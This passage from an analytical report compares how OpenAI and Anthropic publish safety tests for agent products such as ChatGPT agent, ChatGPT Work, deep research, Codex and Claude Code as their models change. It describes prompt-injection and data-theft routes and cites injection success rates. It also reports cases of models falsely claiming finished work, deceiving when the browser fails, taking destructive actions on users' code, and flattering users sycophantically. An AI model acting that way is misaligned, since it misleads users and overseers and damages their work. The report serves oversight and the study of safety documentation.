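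But this is a reason to publish results late, and OpenAI seems not to have published any. It could have run the injection tests from the July card on the old and new models, then released the percentages a few weeks after the patch. Those percentages would not have revealed any particular attack. OpenAI had done something similar that autumn for ChatGPT's default model.

Test results would also have shown whether the retraining had side effects. An agent that has learned to distrust instructions on web pages might ignore legitimate ones, or ask for confirmation more or less often than before. OpenAI wrote that its method was showing "early promise", but the post doesn't include the attacker's success rate before or after the retraining. The update may well have made Atlas safer, but readers can't verify that from the post.

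OpenAI announced the new model in a blog post, but someone who followed only the Atlas release notes would have missed it. The entries just before and after the post, dated December 18 and January 15, mostly cover tabs, shortcuts and imports, and the only item under "Agent" is a fix for conversation titles.

The release notes do include a later change to the agent's behavior. On February 24, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had reduced the agent's "laziness", so that the agent would persist with tedious tasks such as going through hundreds of emails. OpenAI did not say whether the change came from a new model or new instructions, and it gave no safety results.

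This improvement also affects the risk of prompt injection. Anyone can send a user an email, so an agent that reads hundreds gives an attacker more opportunities than one that stops after twenty. In the December post, OpenAI had advised users not to ask the agent to review their emails and take whatever action was needed.

### The pages that OpenAI left online

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on August 9. The release notes have no similar entry for ChatGPT agent. On June 4, they still listed agent mode among the features restricted by Lockdown Mode, a new security setting.

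OpenAI updated some of the old pages but not others. It marked the ChatGPT agent launch post as outdated. The help page opens with a notice that ChatGPT agent is no longer available and that users should use ChatGPT Work instead. Further down, the same page still lists the plans on which agent mode is "currently available", with monthly limits of 40 messages for Plus users and 400 for Pro users. It also describes watch mode in the present tense and refers readers to the July 2025 card for more on prompt injection safeguards.

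The card has no notice that the product is gone, although OpenAI put one on the o3 card. Atlas has a smaller version of the same problem, because OpenAI's help collection still lists a setup guide for the browser near an article about its shutdown.

These leftovers do little direct harm because people can no longer open the product. The bigger risk is that someone will assume the old card also describes ChatGPT Work, because the help page recommends Work at the top and the card further down.

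### ChatGPT Work and its changing models

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026, in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*. Work uses technology from Codex and can spend hours on a project, with access to the user's files and connected apps. It can also run scheduled tasks while the user is away, and on a desktop computer it can click and type in other programs.

Work launched on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released the same day in three versions. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes Sol as the most powerful, Luna as the one designed for speed, and Terra as a balance between the two. The ChatGPT release notes then record these changes:

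| Date in 2026 | Change to ChatGPT Work |
|---|---|
| August 25 | The browser on web and mobile can use some sites that require a login |
| September 22 | OpenAI adds GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| September 29 | OpenAI adds GPT-6.1 Sol, starting with Pro users |
| October 26 | OpenAI adds GPT-6.1 Terra and changes some default presets |

By the end of September, some subscribers could also use GPT-6 Astra in Work. OpenAI disclosed all of these changes. When it updated the models for ordinary chat on August 6 and October 7, it also stated that the models in Work and Codex would stay the same. It never informed users of ChatGPT agent this clearly.

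The preset change of October 26 is the easiest to miss. Some Plus and Pro users may now see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort in a default preset that used to offer GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Someone who relies on the presets could therefore switch models without choosing to. The release notes do not identify the affected users.

### Which safety tests apply to Work

OpenAI's system cards for its general models now include many of the tests that matter for an agent. The GPT-5.6 card has sections on prompt injection, accidental destruction of data, and user confirmations while the model operates a computer. In April, while ChatGPT agent was still available, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) already had a section on confirmations.

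This arrangement lets OpenAI replace the model in Work without leaving users to rely on test results for the old one, as long as the company repeats the tests for every new model.

In early August, about four weeks after Work came out, OpenAI added new, improved prompt injection results for GPT-5.6 to the card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks directly through chat rarely worked, but those through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The latter are the main concern for an agent like Work.

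*OpenAI system card* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Tabbit, gives more specific figures, which Tabbit marks as unverified. According to these figures, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack through connected apps and 91% of those through search and function calls (requests a model sends to other software). It asked for confirmation in 98% of financial cases, 99% of high-risk cases and 93% of general cases. The 93% figure, if correct, is close to ChatGPT agent's 91%, but the tests may differ.

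The newer models have safety documents too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to take destructive actions in realistic tests of browsing and office work. OpenAI also lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below "High" for cybersecurity, but now treats all three versions of GPT-5.6 as "High" for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Someone who applied the 2025 card to Work would therefore underestimate its hacking ability.

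Work still has no published tests of the whole product like those OpenAI ran on dots. Like dots, Work handles recurring tasks across many apps, so it could also fail to keep the permissions of different jobs separate. The Codex results in the dots appendix may be a reasonable guide because Work is built on Codex technology, but OpenAI does not seem to have published an equivalent appendix for Work.

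OpenAI's approach to supervision has changed even more than its approach to testing. Watch mode kept users at the screen. But in August, when OpenAI gave Work support for sites with a login, it told users they could hand off a task and step away. It also promised that Work would always ask before consequential actions, such as completing a payment.

Some of the supervision is now automated. With auto-review, OpenAI's most advanced models examine important actions in connected tools before Work carries them out. GPT-6 Astra came with additional monitoring that can pause a conversation when the agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. These checks could easily be better than watch mode, which relied on a person paying attention to a slow and often dull process. But OpenAI's announcements of the two checks include no detection rates, and the ChatGPT agent card had none for watch mode.

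Confirmations now also depend on the user's settings. Since June 2026, users have been able to choose whether ChatGPT asks every time before using a connected app, only before making changes, or only before important changes. In September, OpenAI applied the user's general setting to new connections with health data. By default, that setting lets ChatGPT take "low-risk actions" without asking each time. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of the health feature's users had already chosen not to be asked every time. Users therefore can't predict from the confirmation rate in a model's card how often ChatGPT will ask them, because two people with the same model may have chosen different settings.

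## Deep research and its successive models

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI built ChatGPT agent partly from it in July 2025 but kept the original in ChatGPT's tools menu, where it outlasted the agent. Deep research has run on at least three models, but its only system card covers the first.

| In use from | Model | Safety document |
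|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | An early version of o3 | None until February 25, 2025, then the deep research card |
| April 24, 2025 | A version of o4-mini, alongside o3 | The general card for o3 and o4-mini |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | The general GPT-5.2 card from December 2025 |
| Probably June 12, 2026, at the latest | A later model that OpenAI has not named | Depends on the model |

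### The launch came before the card

OpenAI first offered deep research to Pro subscribers, with up to 100 queries a month. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) describes its model as a version of "the upcoming OpenAI o3 model" adapted for browsing and data analysis. OpenAI did not release o3 itself until April, so for more than two months the public could use o3 only through deep research.

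The day after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the post saying it had rated the model "Medium" risk and would publish a system card when it extended access to Plus subscribers. It published the card on February 25, so Pro subscribers used the product for 23 days without published test results.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, regretted the lack of a card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming". The blog post *We're in Deep Research*, which quotes him, calls the launch a breach of the spirit of developers' public safety commitments. The post also argues that OpenAI should include deep research in its dangerous-capability tests of every new model, and should have done so with o3-mini, released two days earlier. This makes sense because someone trying to misuse a new model can use deep research alongside it.

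OpenAI wrote that it had tested deep research thoroughly before launch and spent the following weeks on further tests of selected risks. Releasing to a small group first is sensible while tests are still finding problems. But OpenAI could have published the results it already had, and the delay came when outsiders knew least about o3.

### What the original card tested

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) focuses on the risks of a model that reads many web pages and combines what it finds. OpenAI says a prompt injection in a hostile page could make the report wrong, for example by getting the model to recommend a particular product. It could also trick the model into revealing private data, such as an API key (a kind of password for software) in the user's question.

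OpenAI tested five kinds of attack, with and without images. Some were meant to make the model answer "hacked", and others to make it advertise a website. Before OpenAI added its defenses, about 3% of the text-only attacks and 11% of those with images succeeded. Afterwards, only 2 of 1,166 attempts succeeded.

All five attacks tried to change the answer, so the card has no success rate for data theft. To guard against theft, OpenAI did not let the model construct web addresses or visit arbitrary ones. Otherwise, the model could put a stolen key in an address and send it to the attacker's site. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack, so it could still work after the model changes, as long as OpenAI keeps the restriction in place.

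A person's address, job and hobbies may each be easy to find online, but a tool that collects them from dozens of sites can produce a profile that would help a stalker. To reduce this risk, OpenAI revised its policies on personal data, created new training examples and added a blocklist. In privacy tests, the launched version scored 96% on 55 handwritten prompts and 98% on 200 synthetic ones. A version that OpenAI called "rails free" scored 69% and 78%. OpenAI doesn't define the term, but it presumably means a version without these protections, which would suggest that they made a large difference.

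On other tests, the model usually scored between OpenAI's older models. It produced safe answers to 93% of jailbreak attempts in StrongREJECT, compared with 89% for GPT-4o and 99% for o1. Red teamers who asked for risky advice, such as help planning an attack, judged it safer than GPT-4o in 59% of comparisons but safer than o3-mini in only 45%. One red teamer used it to find the communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

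On questions about people, deep research had a hallucination rate of 13%, compared with 20% for o1 and 30% for GPT-4o. OpenAI found that the 13% figure overstated the model's errors, because the model had sometimes found newer information than the answer key contained. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that readers can catch most invented claims by checking the references, but can't easily notice when the search has missed an important fact. The card has no test for such omissions.

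### The "Medium" ratings

OpenAI rated deep research "Medium" for cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It was the first OpenAI model to reach "Medium" for cybersecurity. OpenAI also warned that, based on several biology tests, its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would warrant a "High" rating.

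Web access made these tests harder to interpret because the model could look up the answers. In hacking challenges, for example, it could find a published solution instead of breaking into the system. OpenAI began blocking sites that contained answers. It also counted the suspect attempts in its most generous estimate of the model's hacking ability, which was still below "High".

In the card, OpenAI considered deep research poorly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive to run and available only in small monthly quotas. Two months later, OpenAI raised the quotas and introduced a cheaper version. Pro subscribers went from 120 queries a month to 250, which is still far too few for a mass campaign. OpenAI's conclusion probably still held, but the card did not reflect the higher quotas or the cheaper version.

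### The lighter version of April 2025

The cheaper version ran on a form of o4-mini. Subscribers who used up their allowance for the full version switched to it automatically, so the same person could get reports from two models in one month.

OpenAI announced the lighter version and named its model in an update to the launch post, but the update mentioned no safety tests. Earlier that month, OpenAI had published a system card for o3 and o4-mini, but neither of the card's two product addenda covers deep research. The prompt injection and privacy results from February came from a different model, and the announcement does not show whether the smaller one performs as well.

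### How OpenAI disclosed the move to GPT-5.2

On February 10, 2026, OpenAI announced on X that deep research now ran on GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. The Decoder reports that deep research had previously run on o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's release notes for the same day describe only the new controls, which let users limit a search to chosen websites, connect more apps, edit the research plan and redirect the work while it was running. The next entry names GPT-5.2, but it is about the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant, a chat model. OpenAI also updated the launch post that day, again without naming the model.

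OpenAI announced the change immediately in a post on X, and the technology press reported it. But a post on X is a poor long-term record. Someone who wants to know months later which model wrote a report will probably look in the release notes or on the product's page, and neither has the answer.

The Decoder's report also doesn't specify which GPT-5.2 model deep research used. The family includes Instant, Thinking and Pro, and OpenAI may have trained a special version for browsing, as it did with o3. Thinking seems the most likely basis, because deep research reasons for many minutes.

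On March 19, OpenAI announced that it would remove the "legacy deep research mode" on March 26. It did not name the model in that mode either, though it was probably the old o3 version.

### What the GPT-5.2 card covers

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out two months before the swap and does not mention deep research. The table compares the update with the original card, using the scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

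| Subject | Deep research card | GPT-5.2 card |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attacks in online content, with and without images | Attacks in simulated email connectors and function calls |
| Personal data | 255 prompts written for deep research | One category in a general test of difficult conversations |
| Jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 93% safe | 97.5% safe on a harder selection |
| Factual errors | Questions about people | Prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations |
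| Honesty when the browser fails | No test | Deceptive in 9.1% of cases |
| Biological and chemical risk | Medium | High |
| Cybersecurity | Medium | Below High |
| Persuasion | Medium | No rating |

The new card is better in some respects. The broken-browser test suits a research product, because a model that can't open a page may make up the page's contents. OpenAI also reports a hallucination rate with browsing of below 1% in five fields, including market research and academic essays. GPT-5.2 is probably also more resistant to jailbreaks than the old model, because OpenAI had removed the easiest examples from the test.

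GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 96.6% on personal data, almost the same as the old model's 96% on the handwritten prompts, but the two tests differ. OpenAI took the new one from difficult ChatGPT conversations in general, so the score does not measure how well the model refuses to compile a profile of someone from dozens of websites.

The prompt injection tests cover only part of the product. GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted 97.8% of the attacks through email and 99.6% of those through function calls. The email test is useful because deep research gained access to more connected apps on the day of the swap. But the card has no separate test of attacks in web pages, where deep research finds much of its material. OpenAI also cautions that it trained the models on data from the same sets, so the scores overstate how well these models would resist new attacks.

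OpenAI rated GPT-5.2 "High" for biological risk as a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent, so the higher rating does not necessarily mean that the model is much more dangerous. A third document, the GPT-5 card, describes the safeguards that come with the rating. The GPT-5.2 card does not specify whether those safeguards cover deep research. Persuasion and model autonomy no longer appear because OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework by then.

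### Is a model card enough?

There is a good case for relying on the GPT-5.2 card. In February 2025, OpenAI had no separate card for o3, so the deep research card also had to serve as o3's card. A year later, GPT-5.2 had been in ChatGPT for two months and already had a full card. OpenAI had also run one of its biology tests with browsing on, blocking sites that might contain the answers and reviewing suspicious attempts by hand.

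Deep research can also do less damage than an agent that can act. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, it reads from connected apps but doesn't change anything in them. A hidden instruction therefore shouldn't be able to make it send an email or delete a file.

These arguments work well for hacking ability and resistance to jailbreaks, but a little less well for biology. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent outperformed o3 mainly on tasks that required finding and combining sources, which is what deep research does.

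GPT-5.2's model card is not enough to judge how well deep research protects privacy. The gap between 69% and 96% in the original test suggests that much of the protection came from measures OpenAI had developed for deep research. GPT-5.2 may have similar or better protections, but its card includes no test that would show this.

The same is true of data theft. Since its launch, deep research has been able to read a user's uploaded files and unfamiliar web pages for the same report, and the February 2026 update let it read from more connected apps. A hostile page could contain instructions to find something in the files or apps and pass it on. OpenAI restricts deep research in Lockdown Mode, its optional setting against such theft. Users can also limit a search to sites they trust, but by default it covers the public web. The old restriction on web addresses would block one obvious route for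 stolen data, but the help page does not mention that restriction.

Deep research needed a short addendum for GPT-5.2, whether or not the law required one. OpenAI could have rerun its 255 privacy prompts and more than a thousand injection tests, and added a test for data theft.

OpenAI did publish a separate document for Codex, the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, which covers a version of GPT-5.2 adapted for coding and product safeguards such as limits on network access. Putting Codex first was reasonable because a coding agent can do more damage and its model had extra training. If OpenAI also trained a special version of GPT-5.2 for deep research, the lack of an addendum for that version is harder to defend.

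On April 24, 2026, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5.2 card on whether monitors can detect misbehavior by reading the model's reasoning. Deep research had been using GPT-5.2 for ten weeks by then, but OpenAI added nothing about deep research.

### Which model runs deep research now?

None of OpenAI's main pages about the product answers this. In the web version of the original card, OpenAI still describes the model as an early o3 and has added no notice about later models. The launch post is more misleading because it looks current. It has dated updates up to February 2026 but names only o3 and o4-mini as models that run deep research.

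The help page says deep research runs on "the latest models" and that users can choose a legacy model instead, but it doesn't name any of these models. This wording warns users that the model will change but doesn't help them find the right safety document.

Deep research probably no longer runs on GPT-5.2. OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on June 12, 2026, and moved existing conversations to GPT-5.5. It did not name a model for deep research in its release notes between then and October 30. GPT-5.5 is a plausible successor, since OpenAI lists online research among its intended uses, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. OpenAI may have announced a replacement elsewhere, as it did on X in February, so there isn't enough evidence to call this a silent change.

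The web version of the original card also has an error that makes it less useful as a historical record. The first table in the PDF lists the product's risks and the safeguards against each. In its place, the web version has a table of Preparedness thresholds, with categories that OpenAI adopted only after publishing the card. Someone who reads only the web version will miss some of the original safeguards, including the filters on disallowed output.

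## Codex and Claude Code, documented model by model

OpenAI has put about twenty models into Codex, its coding agent, since May 2025, and most of them arrived with published safety tests. Deep research had only one such document of its own. Codex is better documented mainly because OpenAI publishes these documents for individual models, so each new model tends to bring a new one. When OpenAI changes Codex without changing the model, nothing prompts an update. Anthropic documents its coding agent, Claude Code, in much the same way.

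### Codex's models and their safety documents

Dates in OpenAI's *Codex changelog*, ChatGPT's release notes and the safety documents give this sequence:

| In Codex from | Model | Safety document | Agent tests in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2025 | codex-1, in the cloud | Addendum to the o3 and o4-mini card, same day | Prompt injection, malware requests, false claims of finished work |
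| May 16, 2025 | codex-mini-latest, on the user's computer | None found | None |
| September 15, 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Addendum to the GPT-5 card, same day | Prompt injection, malware requests |
| November 2025 | GPT-5-Codex, updated under the same name | None found | None |
| November 2025 | GPT-5-Codex-Mini | None found | None |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | None found | None |
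| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Its own card, November 18 | Prompt injection, malware requests, destructive actions |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Update to the GPT-5 card | Prompt injection |
| December 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Addendum to the GPT-5.2 card, same day | Destructive actions, requests for help with hacking |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Its own card, same day | Destructive actions |
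| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | General card, March 5 | Prompt injection, destructive actions, confirmations |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | General card, April 23 | Prompt injection, destructive actions, confirmations |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | General card, July 9 | Prompt injection, destructive actions, confirmations |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | General card, September 3 | Prompt injection, destructive actions |
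| September 22, 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Appendix to the Astra card, same day | Unclear |
| September 29, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | None found | None |
| October 26, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum | Unclear |

OpenAI gave a small group of partners early access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. It published its first document on the model, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), on June 26, about two weeks before the general release.

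The most surprising gap is GPT-5.1-Codex, which became the default model for people running Codex on their own macOS and Linux computers the day it came out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published that week, names two other models in its title and introduction. The gap was short because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max became the default within about a week, but OpenAI kept the older model available.

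The smaller models also matter, because Codex began suggesting GPT-5-Codex-Mini to users who had reached 90% of their five-hour usage limit. A programmer could therefore start a job on a model with published injection tests and finish it on one without any.

Codex users have one big advantage over users of ChatGPT agent because they can see which model they are using. OpenAI names each new default in the changelog, and users can keep a particular model by naming it in a settings file. When OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna, it said in its release notes that the Codex desktop app would keep any model the user had picked by hand.

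A visible model name still doesn't identify a specific checkpoint. OpenAI warned developers in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025) that it would regularly update the model behind the name GPT-5-Codex. It released one such update in November. OpenAI called the update minor, but the improvements it listed included fewer destructive actions, such as running "git reset", a command that can erase a programmer's recent work. The announcement has no test results, so it doesn't document the change.

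### Internet access arrived before the safety document

The first addendum went out of date after 18 days, and the model had nothing to do with it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) described a version of Codex that worked on a copy of the user's code in a container, an isolated workspace on OpenAI's servers. The container could reach the internet during setup, but not while the model was in control. OpenAI listed four risks specific to Codex: harmful requests, coding mistakes, prompt injection and false claims of finished work. The lack of internet access was a safeguard against the first three.

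On June 3, 2025, OpenAI let Codex users turn on internet access. It was off by default, and users could limit it to certain sites and types of web request. OpenAI put a dated note about this at the top of its launch post, *Introducing Codex* (2025), but the text below it still describes an agent that cannot reach external websites. The addendum's web page has no such note and still describes a container with "no internet access".

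OpenAI next described network access in a Codex safety document on September 15, when it released GPT-5-Codex. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) explains that users had asked for the choice, and warns that internet access could lead to prompt injection or leaked passwords. The explanation is good, but it came three and a half months late, apparently because OpenAI waited for a new model before updating Codex's safety documentation.

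The original addendum lists what could go wrong without the sandbox, the restrictions that isolate the agent. With network access, Codex might flood a website with requests or destroy data in a remote database. On a user's computer, it might delete local files. OpenAI already offered Codex CLI, a version that ran on users' computers, and made codex-mini-latest its default model on the day of the addendum. So the version with the published tests was also the one with the strongest isolation.

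The injection test also suited the isolated version better. Codex-1 ignored 98% of the attacks, and GPT-5-Codex got the same score in September. In OpenAI's two examples, the attack tells the model to abandon its task or to print "HACKED!" at the end. Neither involves stealing the user's code, which OpenAI lists among the possible harms. An attack could not send code anywhere while internet access was off, but by September it was no longer off for every user.

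OpenAI also stopped reporting results from one of the original tests. Early versions of Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as editing code that didn't exist. After training, codex-1 reported that it couldn't do such tasks in 85% of cases, up from 15%. The remaining answers were false or evasive. The addendum for GPT-5-Codex and the documents for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex contain no new figure.

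### Destructive actions

The best series of results for Codex comes from a test of whether models avoid destructive actions, which OpenAI introduced in November 2025. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports the first scores, and later cards extend the series. Codex models were more likely to try something destructive when they found changes the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. In March 2026, OpenAI added a harder test with long sessions, in which the model had to undo its own work without touching the user's.

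| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves the user's work in long sessions | Undoes its own work perfectly in long sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 66% | No result | No result |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70% | No result | No result |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75% | No result | No result |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 18% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 8% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 53% | 18% |
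| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 57% | 52% |

OpenAI went back and tested older models, so readers can compare seven models on the same task. Deep research and ChatGPT agent have no record of this kind.

A single test can miss a lot. GPT-5.3-Codex was a big improvement on GPT-5.2-Codex by the original measure, but in long sessions it preserved the user's work less than half as often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the card for its successor, reported the second result a month after GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Someone who read only GPT-5.3-Codex's own card would have got the wrong impression, especially since OpenAI was promoting these models for long tasks.

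The 66% in the first row could belong to either of two versions of GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI had updated the model earlier that November to make it less destructive, and the card does not specify which version OpenAI tested. If it was the updated one, the version released in September was probably worse.

### The prompt injection tests are not one series

Prompt injection results are harder to follow because OpenAI changed the test. The scores below are the share of attacks that each model resisted:

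| Test and where OpenAI reported it | Results |
|---|---|
| Attacks during coding tasks in Codex (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card) | codex-1 98%, GPT-5-Codex 98%, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 100% |
| Attacks through connected apps (GPT-5.4 card) | GPT-5.1 Thinking 78.1%, GPT-5.2 Thinking 97.9%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 99.8% |
| Attacks through function calls (GPT-5.4 card) | GPT-5.1 Thinking 100%, GPT-5.2 Thinking 99.6%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 97.8% |
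| Attacks through connected apps (GPT-5.5 card) | GPT-5.1 Thinking 64.9%, GPT-5.2 Thinking 97.1%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 99.8%, GPT-5.5 96.3% |

OpenAI last reported a result for the Codex test in November 2025, and it was a perfect score. That is a reasonable motive for retiring a test, but the next Codex document, the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum, has no replacement. In its introduction, OpenAI promises details of "specialized safety training for harmful tasks and prompt injections", but the addendum has no section on prompt injection. The sentence is almost identical to one in the previous card, so OpenAI probably copied it without checking that it still applied.

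The later tests cover attacks that arrive through email and other software. Those routes matter for Codex too, but the earlier score of 100% and the later score of 96.3% can't be compared because the tests use different attacks.

Even the two rows for connected apps don't match. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 78.1% in March and 64.9% in April, while the scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking hardly changed. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop. As in earlier cards, it used the latest versions of older models, so GPT-5.1 Thinking may have changed. A revised test that was harder only for the weaker model could also explain the lower score.

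The April card also omits the function-call test, on which GPT-5.4 Thinking had done worse than its predecessors, and the March warning that the test attacks came from the same data as the training attacks. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's analysis inadequate. He argued that 99.8% was far too high a score for a realistic test and that OpenAI had not described what it was measuring. He still took the fall to 96.3% as a sign that GPT-5.5 was similar to GPT-5.4 Thinking or modestly worse, which seems about right.

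### Changes to Codex between cards

Codex changes much faster than its models. The changelog lists at least 17 versions of Codex CLI from December 2025 and January 2026, and several changed safeguards. OpenAI removed an experimental feature that assessed the risk of commands. It let users who approved a command also allow others that began the same way. It also closed a loophole that allowed an organization's managed settings to be overridden, and fixed the Windows version so that it asked before running unsafe commands in read-only mode.

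Nobody would expect a system card for each of these changes. The cards describe the sandbox in general terms, and that description mostly remained accurate. It was also updated for larger changes. In November 2025, OpenAI described the built-in Windows sandbox as experimental. By the time of the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum in December, commands on Windows ran in a sandbox by default.

OpenAI seems to have stopped describing Codex's sandbox in its system cards when it moved Codex to general-purpose models. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has sections on the sandbox and on network access, but the cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have neither. The omission is understandable because those models also run in ordinary ChatGPT, but it leaves the GPT-5.3-Codex card, published in February 2026, as the best safety document on how Codex isolates its agent. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a new version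 of Codex Cloud with reusable environments and tasks that continue while the user's computer is asleep. Readers can't tell from the February card whether the same restrictions apply to this version.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution after the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. The codex-1 addendum has no "High" rating in any category.

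OpenAI previously trained a single confirmation policy into the model. With GPT-5.4, it moved part of the rules into a written policy in the system prompt, and developers can supply their own. OpenAI says this lets it fix problems quickly. It also makes confirmation rates depend on the wording of the policy used in the test. GPT-5.4 Thinking asked for confirmation in 94% of general cases, but OpenAI or a developer could change that figure by rewriting the policy, without changing the model.

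### Claude Code and Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic does not seem to have published a separate system card for Claude Code. It publishes one for each major Claude model, and the model usually reaches Claude Code the same day. Users can choose either an exact version or a family name such as Opus, which switches to newer versions over time.

Anthropic's cards include tests of agents. The Claude Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, covers malicious requests in Claude Code and prompt injection during coding, computer use and web browsing. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's cards much fuller than OpenAI's. The Claude Opus 4.7 card includes a prompt injection score for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which he used to check OpenAI's own figure. Such comparisons are valuable because they put rival models through the same test, although Anthropic has an interest in the result.

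The figures for Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, have the same weakness as OpenAI's. When the agent launched as a research preview in August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2% across 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. In November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Opus 4.5 against an attacker that adapted its methods and could try many times. The improvement is probably real, since the later attacker was stronger. But the model, the safeguards and the test had all changed, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new model.

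Claude Code also shows how an agent can get worse while its model stays the same. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about quality, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product:

- On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.
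- On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter, which hurt the quality of the code. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic had explained the lower default in a message inside the product, so that was an announced change. It does not seem to have announced the other two changes when it made them, which would make them silent. The worst effect of the March 26 change, however, was an accident. An earlier decline, in August and September 2025, came from bugs in Anthropic's servers. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose.

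Anthropic's account is about code quality, and there is no evidence that any of the three changes made Claude Code less safe. But an agent that forgets why it is doing something could plausibly also forget a user's restriction. The model's system card couldn't have reported the effects of these changes, because Anthropic tested the model before making them.

### How well the arrangement works

Documenting safety model by model works well for questions about the model. Codex users usually get a current risk rating and score for destructive actions, often on launch day. OpenAI has also begun testing models on work that resembles real use of Codex. For GPT-5.5, it reran parts of recent internal coding sessions with the new model to look for misbehavior.

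Documentation organized by model makes it hard to learn about Codex as a whole product, and the same is true of ChatGPT Work, which shares models with Codex. Someone using GPT-6 Sol in Codex has to start with the GPT-6 Astra card and find the appendix on Sol. For a description of the sandbox, they need the GPT-5.3-Codex card from seven months earlier, then the changelog and help pages to see what has changed since. The only published injection tests designed for Codex are in documents from 2025. TechRepublic recommends testing an agent's connectors, uploads and browsing tools as well as its model, and these are the parts that documents about models are most likely to leave out.

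## ChatGPT's default model and the use of release notes

A new Codex model usually has a new name and often a new safety document. ChatGPT's default model often changes without a new name, and users then mostly have to rely on release notes. The default also has a very large audience. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes Instant as the everyday model for "hundreds of millions of people".

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and promised to announce even subtle changes in future, along with their known limitations. It has mostly announced changes since then, but has rarely described their known limitations.

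### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on April 24 and finished the next day. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year without changing the model's name. In the release notes for April 25, OpenAI wrote that the model would be better at science and math problems and at deciding when to save memories. It also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive.

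Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported delusions and destructive plans, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Nobody has published a count of the people who acted on such answers.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the new version could reach many people in just a few days.

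### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but praised the second, published on May 2, and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

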